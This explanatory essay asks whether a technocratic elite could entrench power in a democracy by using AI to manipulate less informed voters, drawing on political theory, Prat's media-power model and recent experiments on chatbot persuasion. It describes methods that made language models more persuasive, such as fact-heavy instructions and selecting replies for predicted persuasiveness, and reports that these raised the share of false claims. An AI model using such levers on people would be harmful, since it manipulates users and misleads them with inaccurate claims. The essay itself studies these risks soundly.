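# Could a technocratic elite use AI to entrench control over a democracy by manipulating the less informed?

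## The claim and the terms it rests on

Technocracy is rule by people who hold or claim power because of what they know. Every modern democracy has some of it. Central bankers set interest rates and medical regulators license drugs, mostly without interference from elected politicians. A *technocratic elite* is a small group whose power, or claim to power, rests on expertise or on control of technical systems. This definition covers both a company that builds AI and a ministry full of economists.

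The worry is that a technocratic elite could use AI to manipulate the less informed and so keep control of a democracy while elections continue as usual. *The less informed* are citizens who know little about politics and rarely follow it. The term doesn't refer to intelligence, so it includes a brilliant surgeon who never reads political news. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have given this old fear a new form because they can hold a separate conversation with each of millions of people.

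The argument has five steps:

1. Attention to politics, and knowledge of it, are unequal.
2. People with little of either are easier to steer.
3. AI makes steering cheap, personal and hard to notice.
4. A small group controls the AI.
5. That group can therefore win consent repeatedly, and the public cannot remove it.

Any of these steps can fail even if the others hold. People who ignore politics may ignore the persuader too. AI might cut the cost of a message to almost nothing without making it more convincing than a leaflet. The *suppliers* (companies that build and control AI systems that others use) might be rivals, or might sell the same tool to government and opposition alike. And a group could win every argument for two years, then lose office because food prices rose. Someone who gave each step a four-in-five chance, assuming the previous steps held, should give all of them together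 about a one-in-three chance. An elite that could tilt close elections would still be a serious concern, even if it could be voted out.

The claim depends mostly on its last step, *entrenchment*, which means a position of power that its holder can keep even when a well-informed public would remove them. A government that wins five elections because people like the results is not entrenched in this sense. Nobody can observe what the public would do if it were well informed, so evidence for entrenchment is nearly always indirect.

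### A century of earlier versions

The classic statement of the first two steps is *Public Opinion* (1922), by the American journalist Walter Lippmann. It begins with an island where English, French and German residents lived as friends for six weeks after their countries had gone to war, because the mail steamer had not yet brought the news. They were acting on a picture of the world that Lippmann calls a pseudo-environment, made up of the reports and images that stand between people and events they cannot see. Everyone, including experts, relies on such a picture. Outside a few subjects, nobody can check which account is true, so people choose which reporter to trust. A listener can often tell who won a debate but is almost defenceless against a false premise that no debater challenged.

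Lippmann argues that officials supply the picture because they control access to the facts, and that they decide what to withhold based on what they think the public ought to know. He called this the manufacture of consent and thought psychology and mass communication had greatly improved the technique. But he also thought leaders have much more freedom where a policy's burdens are remote or delayed, as in foreign affairs, than where people bear them directly. For example, a nation may believe that higher freight rates will rescue the railways, but the rates will still fail if customers won't pay the resulting prices.

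In lectures in 1926, the philosopher John Dewey accepted much of this diagnosis but rejected the conclusion that policy should be left to insiders. He argued that secrecy and propaganda keep facts from citizens, so nobody knows how well citizens would judge if they had them. In his view, experts should find and publish the facts, and citizens need only be able to judge what those facts mean for their common concerns. He compared citizens to the wearer of a shoe, who knows where it pinches even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. He also argued that experts who form a class apart lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve.

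Dewey also argued that experts, unlike an economic class, could not disguise their rule. If the public were as ignorant and headstrong as the critics described, he thought, it would never submit quietly, and the experts would end up either as tools of big business or sharing power with the masses. Anyone who now fears a hidden technocracy has to explain why Dewey was wrong. The third step is the proposed explanation, that persuasion has become cheap and unobtrusive enough to hide rule by experts.

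Edward Bernays, a founder of the public relations trade, called the deliberate manipulation of mass habits and opinions an important element of democratic society in *Propaganda* (1928). SourceWatch's *Edward Bernays* quotes his claim, from the same book, that recent practice had shown it was possible, within certain limits, to control the masses "without their knowing about it". His later defence in *The Engineering of Consent* (1947) was milder. It describes using research and tried methods to win support for a programme, and equates this with the freedom to persuade and suggest. He wrote that leaders often cannot wait for general understanding in a country where the average adult had six years of schooling.

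Bernays acknowledged that demagogues can use the techniques as successfully as anyone, and that people who don't deserve goodwill can keep it long enough to do a lot of damage. But he also held that the leaders of organised groups can take their followers only where they already want to go, which, if true, limits what the techniques can achieve. His method was also laborious. It called for opinion surveys, interviews with the heads of unions and women's clubs, and separate copy for readers with different amounts of schooling, all work that AI might replace.

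Robert Michels, a sociologist writing before the First World War, studied why leaders are so hard to dislodge, looking at socialist parties and trade unions because they were the organisations most committed to equality. The encyclopedia entry *Michels, Robert* quotes his summary, "Who says organization says oligarchy." *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from his book *Political Parties*, recounts how the early Italian farmworkers' leagues required a four-fifths majority to elect a chief and made negotiators carry a mandate signed by every member. As the work grew, the organisations needed people who knew law and procedure. The parties opened schools to train them, and the members could not replace them at short notice, so expert knowledge made leaders' positions secure. In 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian Chamber resigned in a dispute with their own rank and file, and the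 voters re-elected all but three.

Very little of this requires deceit. According to Michels, most members grumbled now and then but were delighted to have someone else look after their affairs. So a long-lived elite is not in itself evidence of manipulation, with or without AI.

James Burnham's *The Managerial Revolution* (1941) extended the idea from parties to whole societies. According to George Orwell's summary in *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* (Orwell Foundation text), Burnham argued that business executives, technicians, bureaucrats and soldiers would displace the old owners of capital and keep power and privilege for themselves. Critics answered almost at once that the people who decide what is to be done rule over those who merely know how to do it. The objection still has force, because being able to train a persuasive model does not give an engineer the power to choose what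 it argues for. Kierse's conference paper *Democracy in the Age of AI* (2025) connects Burnham and Lippmann to the present and adds a route to unaccountable power that needs no persuasion. When a system rejects someone's claim for benefits, the manager can blame the model, and the claimant has nobody to confront. Kierse gives illustrations of this but no measurements.

The philosopher Jason Brennan, in *Against Democracy* (2016), defends openly giving the informed more power, a system he calls epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. He compares voters to jurors. Jurors who convict a defendant while ignoring the evidence wrong that defendant, and voters also exercise power over other people, who therefore have a claim to competent decisions. The methods he considers include extra votes for citizens who pass a test of political knowledge and a statistical estimate of what the electorate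 would choose if it knew more. One objection is that tests would favour groups who are already well off. Another, which follows from Dewey, is that the examiners can't feel the problems other people live with. Still, the public could see such a scheme and reject it, whereas the five-step argument concerns an elite that gets the same extra power without asking.

### Which elite?

The claim depends a good deal on who the technocratic elite is. *Democratization in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024), the introduction to a special issue of a political science journal, treats technology corporations as a "quasi-governing class" that holds political power without democratic legitimacy. It separately discusses states that use AI to monitor opinion, make decisions by technical means and steer citizens in directions the state prefers. The elite could also be incumbent politicians or wealthy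 donors.

Officials and experts would mostly want people to comply with policies they believe are right, such as a vaccination programme or a carbon tax, and to run those policies without interference. Many have secure jobs whoever wins the election. They would be tempted by the reasoning Bernays described, that the matter is urgent and the public is slow. They usually have to buy their AI from others.

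Suppliers already have the tool, but their political aims would be narrower: light regulation, government contracts and protection from lawsuits. They may have no corporate interest in most of what voters argue about. A supplier could change what an assistant tells all its users in a single afternoon, which no ministry can do, but it could also lose customers if someone found out.

Incumbent politicians need votes by a fixed date. Of the groups considered here, only they can rewrite electoral law or pressure regulators, so they can most directly turn influence into entrenched power. Donors want particular policies and need neither office nor publicity to get them, since they can pay for persuasion as they would for advertising. A donor counts as part of a *technocratic* elite only if the money buys control of a technical system. Lippmann noted a precedent, remarking that the ostensible leader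 often finds that the real leader is a powerful newspaper proprietor.

These groups often disagree with each other. For example, an official drafting an AI law and a supplier lobbying against it are both technocrats, and each wants public support. The fourth step therefore requires either one group that dominates the others or a lasting alliance among them. Showing that few companies build the best models does not establish either condition.

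### Persuasion and manipulation

*Persuasion* means changing what someone thinks or does through any kind of communication. *Manipulation* is influence that works by deceiving people, bypassing their judgement or exploiting weaknesses in it. Much manipulation is therefore also persuasion, so the useful distinction is between manipulative and non-manipulative persuasion.

Suppose a city is about to vote on free buses funded by a local tax, and a resident asks a chatbot about the proposal. If the chatbot gives the cost per household, links to the budget, and presents the best argument on each side, and the resident decides to vote yes as a result, it has persuaded the resident without manipulating them. Inventing an official report showing that the current buses are about to be scrapped would be manipulation, even if free buses were an excellent idea.

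The disputed case is a chatbot that states only true facts but selects them to mislead. It mentions the shorter journeys and the cleaner air, and leaves out a trial in the next city that ran far over budget. All advocates select facts, and nobody accuses a barrister of manipulating the jury by leaving out the other side's case. But the jury knows who is paying the barrister and will hear from an opponent, while the resident may take the chatbot for a neutral reference work and ask nobody else. Lippmann gives a real example from the First World War, when the British, American and German authorities spread the casualty figures for big battles over long periods so that no reader would form a single impression of the total. The practice would have worked as intended even if all the figures were accurate.

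A workable test is whether the influence would persist once the resident knew about it. If the resident learned that the supplier had chosen those facts to win a yes vote and didn't mind, the selection was ordinary advocacy, but it comes much closer to manipulation if the resident would feel tricked and reconsider. The test gives no clear answer for people who would never have thought about it either way, and the argument's own premises imply that many of the less informed are such people.

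### Measuring an effect

Experiments on persuasion mostly don't settle that dispute, because they measure how far opinion moved, not whether it was moved legitimately. For example, researchers using the standard design recruit 2,000 residents and ask them how far they agree, from 0 to 100, that the city should run free buses. The average is 46. The researchers then randomly assign half of the residents to talk with a chatbot that argues for free buses, and the other half, the control group, to talk with the same chatbot about cooking. Afterwards the first group averages 56 and the control group 50.

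The effect is 6 *percentage points* (pp), the gap between the two groups at the end. The first group rose by 10 points, but the control group also rose by 4 without hearing about buses, perhaps because fares went up that week. An effect of 6 points does not mean that 6% of people changed sides. Everyone might have moved by 6 points, or 12% of them by 50 points and the rest not at all, and these would have very different consequences in an election. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues compared the early trials of AI-written political messages by the difference in average attitude between randomised groups. Messages from GPT-3, a model now several generations old, had raised support for policies such as a smoking ban by roughly 2 to 4 points.

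The bus study is a *survey experiment*, meaning that its participants agreed to take part and stayed in the conversation because researchers asked them to. A *field experiment* makes the same comparison in people's ordinary lives, where they can close the chat window. A survey experiment can show how a chatbot affects people who listen, but it provides little evidence of how many people would listen outside the study.

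The estimate is also subject to chance. If individual answers typically lie about 30 points from the average (a standard deviation of 30), then with 1,000 people in each group the margin of error is about 2.6 points either way. The true effect plausibly lies between 3.4 and 8.6 points, around the measured 6, which is enough to show that the chatbot persuades. The second step of the argument is harder to test because it depends on the difference between two effects. Suppose half the participants follow politics and half don't, and the effect is 4 points among the first half and 8 among the second. Each half contains only 500 people per group, and the errors of both estimates add to the uncertainty, so the margin on that 4-point difference is about 5.3 points either way. Because the margin is larger than the difference, the experiment can't establish whether AI persuades the less informed more.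 Halving the margin would take 8,000 participants instead of 2,000.

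## Why political attention is unequal and how that gives influence

Political attention would be unequal even if nobody were lazy or stupid. The economist Anthony Downs explained why in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2025) write that he started from voters' incentives to process political information and predicted that voters would remain rationally ignorant.

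The gain from being informed is the chance that one vote decides the election, multiplied by what the right result is worth to the voter. If that chance is one in a million, and a voter would be $10,000 better off under the better candidate, the gain is one cent. Suppose working out which candidate is better takes 20 hours, and the voter values an hour at $15. Learning then costs $300, or 30,000 times the gain. One cent is also an overestimate, because someone choosing between two candidates at random would pick the better one half the time. The one-in-a-million figure is an assumption, but even with a chance of one in a thousand, the gain would be at most $10.

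The calculation is very different for voters who care about other people. If the better candidate would make 50 million people $100 better off each, the stake is $5 billion, and a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election is worth $5,000. That is enough to justify the 20 hours of reading. Other people follow politics because they enjoy it, as they might follow football, so the hours aren't a burden to them. Downs's argument therefore explains why many people don't inform themselves about politics, but it is little help in predicting who will.

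A small group with a lot at stake in a policy has good reason to follow it closely, as Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A hypothetical sugar quota might cost 50 million households $6 a year each and give the resulting $300 million to 30 producers, or $10 million apiece. An evening spent reading about the quota would be worth more to a household than the money it could save, while each producer can afford a full-time lobbyist. Olson added that the households would struggle to organise even if they all knew about the quota, because each would benefit from repeal whether or not it had helped. Thirty producers can easily see which of them isn't paying its share. They don't have to change anyone's mind as long as the households don't look into the quota. An AI company lobbying over a technical clause on liability is in much the same position, whether or not it has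 a persuasive chatbot.

Politicians also behave differently when voters are watching. In a 2020 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, the economist Andrea Prat describes research on places like Gary, Indiana, whose residents get their news from Chicago, in another state, and so hear less about their own politicians. Such comparisons help separate the effect of news coverage from that of an educated or engaged population. Members of Congress from well-covered districts voted against their party leaders more often and were more likely to appear as witnesses at hearings. In India between 1958 and 1992, areas with more newspaper readers got more public food aid. People who follow little news can therefore lose out even if nobody manipulates them.

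Inattention may also change what candidates offer. *The Politics of Attention* (2018) makes Downs's idea more exact by modeling voters whose effort to learn about policies is proportional to the uncertainty they remove. Its main result is called attention-driven extremism. The intuition is that voters who barely follow politics will miss small differences between candidates, so candidates have to be further apart to be worth learning about.

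### Who follows the news

More news doesn't solve the problem of unequal attention. Herbert Simon said in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in *The Political Economy of Attention*, 2024). Surveys find large gaps in what people know. In the United States, Angelucci and Prat found that awareness of political news stories differed by age, gender, race, party preference and socioeconomic status (MIT Sloan, *Measuring voters’ knowledge of political news*, 2020).

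*Where do people get their news?* (Kennedy and Prat, 2019) uses an online survey from early 2017 that asked more than 72,000 people in 36 countries which news sources they had used in the past week. On average, respondents had used about seven. The paper's statistical model predicts about ten sources for a man with a high income and a graduate degree, and about six for a woman with a low income and no college degree. In the United States, Britain and Australia, roughly one respondent in ten regularly used no more than one source. Among rich countries, those with more unequal incomes also tended to have more unequal news consumption, and the United States was the most unequal in both.

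These figures probably understate the gap. People who join online survey panels are better educated and more interested in politics than the general population, and the survey dropped anyone who had seen no news in the past month. Counting sources is also a crude measure, because a glance at a headline counts the same as an hour of reading. Bang and Sieg (2026) similarly criticize qualitative news surveys for showing that groups differ but not by how many minutes.

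Interest in news has fallen since then. The latest edition of the same annual survey covers almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) reports that 42% of respondents sometimes or often avoid the news, up from 29% in 2017. But some people who avoid the news may know a good deal, such as those who switch off after a week of alarming headlines. Avoidance jumped in Norway and Denmark in 2026, probably in part because of the Greenland crisis. A better proxy for the less informed is the group the Reuters Institute calls casual users, who typically see news once a week and have little or no interest in it. They grew from 16% of respondents in 2021 to 25% in 2026, while "news lovers" fell from 29% to 22%.

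About 10% of respondents get news from chatbots in a given week. Most of them are not casual users, and 38% are news lovers. So far, this use of AI is most common among people who already follow several other sources, contrary to what the five-step argument would suggest.

### How attention turns into votes

In *Media Power*, Prat (2015) works out an upper limit on how much influence unequal attention gives to whoever supplies the news. In his model, two candidates, A and B, compete for office, and each news item favours one or the other. The share of honest news items that favour B is *σ* (sigma), and B is the better candidate if *σ* is above one half. A voter's *bandwidth* is the number of news items they notice or remember from all the sources they follow. They vote for whichever candidate most of those items favour.

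Suppose all the sources are honest, 55% of items favour B, the better candidate, and every voter remembers exactly one item. B then wins with 55% of the vote, even though nearly half the voters chose the worse candidate. Prat proves that with honest media the better candidate wins however little people remember. If they remember more, the margin gets bigger.

Now suppose that someone who wants A to win buys some of the sources and suppresses every item in them that favours B. The effect depends on the owner's *attention share*. A source's share of one voter's attention is one divided by the number of sources that voter follows, or zero if the voter doesn't follow it. The owner's attention share, *a*, is the total share of the owner's sources, averaged over all voters. If each voter remembers one item, a fraction *a* of those items comes from the owner and favours A, so B's vote falls from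 *σ* to (1 − *a*)*σ*. With an attention share of 10%, B's vote falls from 55% to 49.5%, and A, the worse candidate, wins.

Prat defines power as the largest lead that the owner could wipe out. The race is tied when (1 − *a*)*σ* = 1/2, which means *σ* = 1/(2(1 − *a*)). In an honest election B would have led by *σ* − (1 − *σ*), or 2*σ* − 1. Substituting the first expression into the second gives

power = *a* / (1 − *a*)

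with a maximum of 1, where the owner controls every election.

Under the formula, people who follow only one source are very valuable to its owner. In an example with three towns of 1,000 voters each, 400 people in each town watch the same television channel.

| What the 400 viewers follow | Channel's attention share | Power | Widest honest result it could turn into a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 also follow three other sources | 10% | 11% | 56 to 44 |
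| 200 follow only the channel, 200 also follow three others | 25% | 33% | 67 to 33 |
| All 400 follow only the channel | 40% | 67% | 83 to 17 |

In the second town, the 200 people with no other source contribute a full share each and the other 200 contribute a quarter share each, for a total of 250 out of 1,000. The channel has the same ratings in all three towns, so a regulator who looked only at ratings would miss a sixfold difference in power.

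These numbers are for the worst case, in which every voter takes the news at face value, nobody switches to another channel, the owner cares only about winning, and rival outlets don't respond. Kennedy and Prat relax the first assumption by letting only a fraction *ν* (nu) of voters be naive, which changes the formula to *νa*/(1 − *νa*). If a quarter of voters are naive, the channel's power in the second town drops from 33% to just under 7%. Naive here means taking the news at face value, which is different from being uninformed, since someone who knows very little may distrust everything on television. Whether people with less knowledge are easier to persuade is a separate question.

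In the model, paying closer attention sometimes makes people easier to mislead. If voters follow four sources, one of which is slanted towards A, and 60% of honest items favour B, only 45% of the items that reach them favour B. If each voter remembers one item, 45% of them still vote for B. If they remember a huge number of items and count them carefully, they all see a majority for A and vote for the worse candidate. Remembering more would help if more than two thirds of honest items favoured B, because careful counters would then all get it right. But someone who watches a single slanted channel all day gains nothing from remembering more of it. Having other sources would protect people here, as would knowing that one of their sources is slanted.

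The power of real news organisations depends heavily on the share of naive voters, which is hard to observe. Assuming that everyone is naive and remembers a single item, Prat calculated that News Corp, the owner of Fox News, could have overturned a lead of 22 percentage points in the United States in 2012, enough to change the result of almost every presidential election. He then recalibrated the model using published estimates of how much Fox News had changed votes and studies that found no effect for newspapers, and found that about 91% of voters were immune. With these estimates, News Corp still had a 9% chance of swinging a presidential election, which is worrying for a single company but far short of control.

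Kennedy and Prat found that the largest news organisation in the average country had an attention share of about 12% and a maximum power of about 15%. If a quarter of voters were naive, at least one organisation in each of the 36 countries could overturn a lead of 2 points. These estimates are rough. The BBC's power was 34% in the online survey but 65% in a face-to-face survey from the previous year, partly because people in the online survey reported following more sources. In 2017, 72 of the 88 organisations that ranked in some country's top three were mainly broadcasters and only 4 were mainly internet companies, although Facebook made the top three in 14 countries. By 2026, social media and video networks had overtaken television as a source of news in the Reuters Institute survey.

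Kennedy and Prat count aggregators such as Google News as separate sources, because whoever sets the ranking can favour one side without writing any of the articles. By the same reasoning, an AI assistant that summarises the news has its own attention share, even if newspapers supplied every fact in its answers. Its supplier's share would rise a lot if the assistant's summary replaced five sources, but much less if people still read all five.

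In a blog post for the LSE, Kennedy and Prat suggest that future research look for a vicious circle in which unequal information makes it easier for elites to capture the media, captured media protect elite interests, and the resulting income inequality keeps information unequal. This would be a form of entrenchment, but they can't test the hypothesis because their data come from a single year.

### Whether poverty uses up attention

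Lower earners might follow fewer sources because subscriptions cost money, or because they have less free time. Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues (2013), in *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function*, proposed another explanation. They argued that money worries take up *cognitive bandwidth*, the mental capacity a person has free for a task, so less is left for everything else. (Prat's bandwidth is only a count of remembered news items.)

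The researchers first tested this on shoppers in a New Jersey mall. While thinking about a financial problem, such as a car repair costing either $150 or $1,500, participants took a set of visual puzzles often used in IQ tests and a test of how well they could override a first impulse. With the $150 repair, the richer and poorer halves scored about the same. With the $1,500 repair, the richer half did no worse, but the poorer half fell behind by a large margin, around 0.9 standard deviations. This gap disappeared when the same numbers appeared in problems that didn't involve money, so large numbers alone weren't causing it. Paying participants for correct answers didn't remove the gap.

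The second study followed 464 sugarcane farmers in Tamil Nadu, India, who receive most of their income once a year. Before the harvest, 78% had recently pawned belongings, compared with 4% afterwards. They solved an average of 4.35 out of 10 puzzles before the harvest and 5.45 after it. According to Mani and colleagues, differences in nutrition, work effort or free time couldn't explain the change.

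Later work has given the idea less support. Collins reports in *Scarcity* that Wicherts and Scholten reanalysed the mall data and found that the result depended on splitting people into "rich" and "poor" instead of using their actual incomes. Mani and colleagues recovered the effect by pooling three of their experiments, which leaves some doubt about how robust it is. *The duality of poverty*, a replication with students in Colombia, found no sign that thinking about scarcity reduced mental bandwidth. Another team tested poor American households before and after payday and found no difference in cognitive performance.

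*Financial scarcity and cognitive performance* (de Almeida, Scott and colleagues, 2024) combined 29 datasets covering 111,852 people. People under financial strain scored 0.43 standard deviations lower than others. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person under strain does worse than about two thirds of the comparison group. Accounting for education shrank the difference to 0.15, which puts that person below about 56% of the comparison group. Financial strain therefore probably has some effect, though a far smaller one than in the mall study. The paper also mentions a large study in which poor people showed much the same decision-making biases as everyone else.

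The five-step argument hardly depends on the bandwidth effect. Its first step requires only that attention is unequal, and the surveys show that it is, whatever the cause. None of these experiments asked people to judge a political claim. If the effect is real, some poor voters would have less capacity to check a claim even when they want to, and a more secure income might help them as much as better news would. But the less informed also include many comfortable people who find politics dull, and money worries don't explain why they know less.

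### Voting by shortcut

A more serious objection is that voters may not need much knowledge. Someone who has never read a manifesto can still know that one party usually sides with trade unions and the other with employers, and vote accordingly. Downs himself thought party ideologies spared voters from having to study every issue.

The political scientist Arthur Lupia studied California's 1988 ballot, which contained five complicated and competing measures on insurance reform. Voters who knew little about the measures, but knew which one the insurance industry supported, voted much like people who had studied the details. If such shortcuts usually work this well, inattentive voters are much harder to exploit than their scores on a political quiz would suggest.

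They don't always perform this well. Larry Bartels, in *Uninformed Votes* (1996), compared American voters with better-informed people of similar age, income, education and other traits, and estimated how each presidential election would have gone if everyone had been fully informed. Incumbent presidents did about five percentage points better than they would have with fully informed voters. Well-informed people may differ from their neighbours in ways his data didn't capture, so the estimate is uncertain, but a five-point advantage for incumbents is more than enough to decide a close race.

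Shortcuts can also be faked. The Californian voters did well because they knew what insurers wanted and could find out which measure the insurers backed. Someone could have misled them without lying about the details of any of the five measures, by spreading a false report that the industry supported a different one. A manipulator could also create a new shortcut, for example by funding a friendly-sounding drivers' association to issue endorsements. An AI assistant that tells people which measure would suit someone like them is a shortcut too. Few voters could say what the assistant's supplier wants from a ballot measure, though they know roughly what an insurance company wants.

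Mistakes cancel out in Prat's honest-media case because they are independent of each other, whereas people who rely on the same endorsement all go wrong together when it is false. A shortcut that a million people trust usually helps them vote better, but it also makes the group behind it worth capturing. The danger depends mostly on whether anyone has both the motive and the means to expose a false cue. Party labels are fairly reliable because opponents will publicly correct a party that misstates its own position. Nobody is in a position to correct a chatbot's private answer in this way unless the voter also asks elsewhere.

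## How far AI conversation changes political opinion

Early trials with GPT-3 found only small changes in political opinion, but they used fixed written messages. Since 2025, researchers have mostly tested live conversations with much better models, and have often found effects of around 10 points.

The largest test, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), paired 76,977 British adults with 19 language models. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues. Participants could collect their fee after two exchanges, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Opinion moved by 9.4 points in the average condition, compared with a control group that had no such conversation.

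Much of that effect doesn't require a conversation. People who only read a 200-word argument by GPT-4o moved by 6.1 points, and talking to the same model added another 2.9. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but its sample was smaller, which makes a three-point gap easy to miss.

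### What makes a model more persuasive

Bigger models were slightly more persuasive. In the *Science* experiments, persuasion rose by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training. The training that developers add afterwards, which shapes how a model behaves in conversation, could make a larger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, were probably the same size but differed by 3.5 points. The newer one, at 11.8 points, was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are thought to be considerably larger.

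Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. They used about 56,000 conversations to build a second model that predicted how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. For two open-source models, which anyone can download, this added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3. The smaller one, with only 8 billion parameters, became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar to leave much choice. A supplier therefore can't keep this level of persuasion to itself just by having the most computing power.

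The instructions given to the model also affected how persuasive it was. The researchers compared eight, including a simple request to be as persuasive as possible, which had an effect of 8.3 points. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which had an effect of 10.6 points. Two techniques that political scientists have tested with human campaigners did worse than the simple request: moral reframing, which puts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on drawing out the listener's experiences. Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point on average.

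### Voters and candidates

People may change their minds more easily about a policy than about who should be president. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned voters in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. The American experiment had more than 2,300 participants, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with a model instructed to stay respectful and factual.

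The Doctor Will See You Now, a health website, reports that the model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. The model arguing for Donald Trump moved Harris voters only 1.5 points towards him. In later experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the shifts were about 10 points.

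The American effects were probably smaller because voters there had less to learn about the candidates. Trump was the Republican candidate for the third election running, and Harris was the sitting vice-president. Mark Carney had become Canada's prime minister only weeks before its election, and Karol Nawrocki, one of the two leading candidates in Poland, had never held elected office. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier campaign experiments in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about. But this explanation is an inference from three countries that differ in many other ways. Party loyalty may matter more in an American presidential race, or the later experiments may have used more persuasive models.

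### Against advertisements and expert persuaders

*Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (Argyle, 2025), a commentary on both 2025 papers, described AI as effectively, "although not extraordinarily", persuasive. That judgement depends on what else could have persuaded the same people.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, using seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. A video advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 13.5 percentage points, and a conversation with a chatbot raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, the chatbots shifted opinion by 13.6 points and an advertisement shifted it by 5.9. The 5.9-point figure is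 weaker evidence, because a technical fault left viewers with a blank page and the researchers had to adjust a result from an earlier experiment.

These figures measure how many people end up on one side, so they aren't comparable with average movements on a 0 to 100 scale. They also don't show that AI persuades more per minute, since a conversation of seven exchanges takes far longer than the video. Across both experiments, a model refused to argue for its assigned side in only one conversation.

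Comparing AI with expert humans is a harder test of its persuasiveness. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. They didn't tell the 6,923 people being persuaded whether their partner was human. In the first three experiments, the persuaders argued about ten British policy issues. Most of the experts competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters voted on which issues everyone would argue.

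| Persuader | Preparation | Effect on opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people recruited online | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers, typically with about 10,000 past conversations | Received the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
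| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| Six leading AI models | Instructions to supply information | About 13 |

The coaching tool let debaters chat with the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written at any point. It may have helped a little, but the improvement was small enough to be chance. The highest estimated effect for any individual in the first two experiments was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, 4 points below the AI's average. Among people initially opposed to a policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with different groups of humans.

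### Why the number of claims matters

Part of the AI's advantage is speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI answered almost instantly with an average of 294 words, which left room for more facts. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or roughly one every 23 seconds in a conversation of typical length.

Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to about 55 words per reply and made it wait about 92 seconds before answering. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, its effect fell by 4.2 points, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. People kept talking to it for just as many exchanges, so they weren't simply giving up. But they rated both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned nearly 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. Their enjoyment and sense of being understood fell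 only about half as much, and they thought it seemed more human.

Other results also link persuasion to the number of claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared their eight instructions in the earlier *Science* experiments, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

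The number of claims probably explains only part of the AI's lead. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they still made fewer than five. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many but was only as persuasive as they were. The debaters' individual claims must have been more persuasive, or they must have persuaded people in other ways as well. The written format also suited the AI better. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, when people commonly speak at around 150, and the software stopped them from pasting prepared text or typing while they waited. The AI's lead might be smaller in a spoken conversation, which the experiments didn't include.

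Chen and colleagues tested the instruction that had worked best in the *Science* experiments, which was to supply facts and evidence, and found no overall advantage. It raised the persuasive effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations with more named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Opinions changed most in conversations that urged people to do something, such as call their representative. But the change in opinion could easily have come first, because a model may suggest a call only after the person has been persuaded.

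When Lin's team forbade their model to use facts, it became less persuasive. Chen and colleagues point out that such a ban may make a model worse at arguing in general. Slowing the AI down has a similar weakness, because it changes the length and pace of the replies as well as the number of claims. Together, the experiments make it likely that large amounts of information explain much of AI's advantage over human typists, but they don't show that telling any given model to use more facts will make it more persuasive.

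### What happens to accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 claims from the *Science* experiments, and it rated 81% as accurate. They compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The choices that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Instructions to supply facts lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one experiment. Choosing replies for their predicted persuasiveness also lowered the open-source models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

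The researchers also estimated the effect of combining all the most effective choices. Opinion would move by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. The model would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, so the listener would hear about seven false claims, whereas listeners heard about one in an average conversation.

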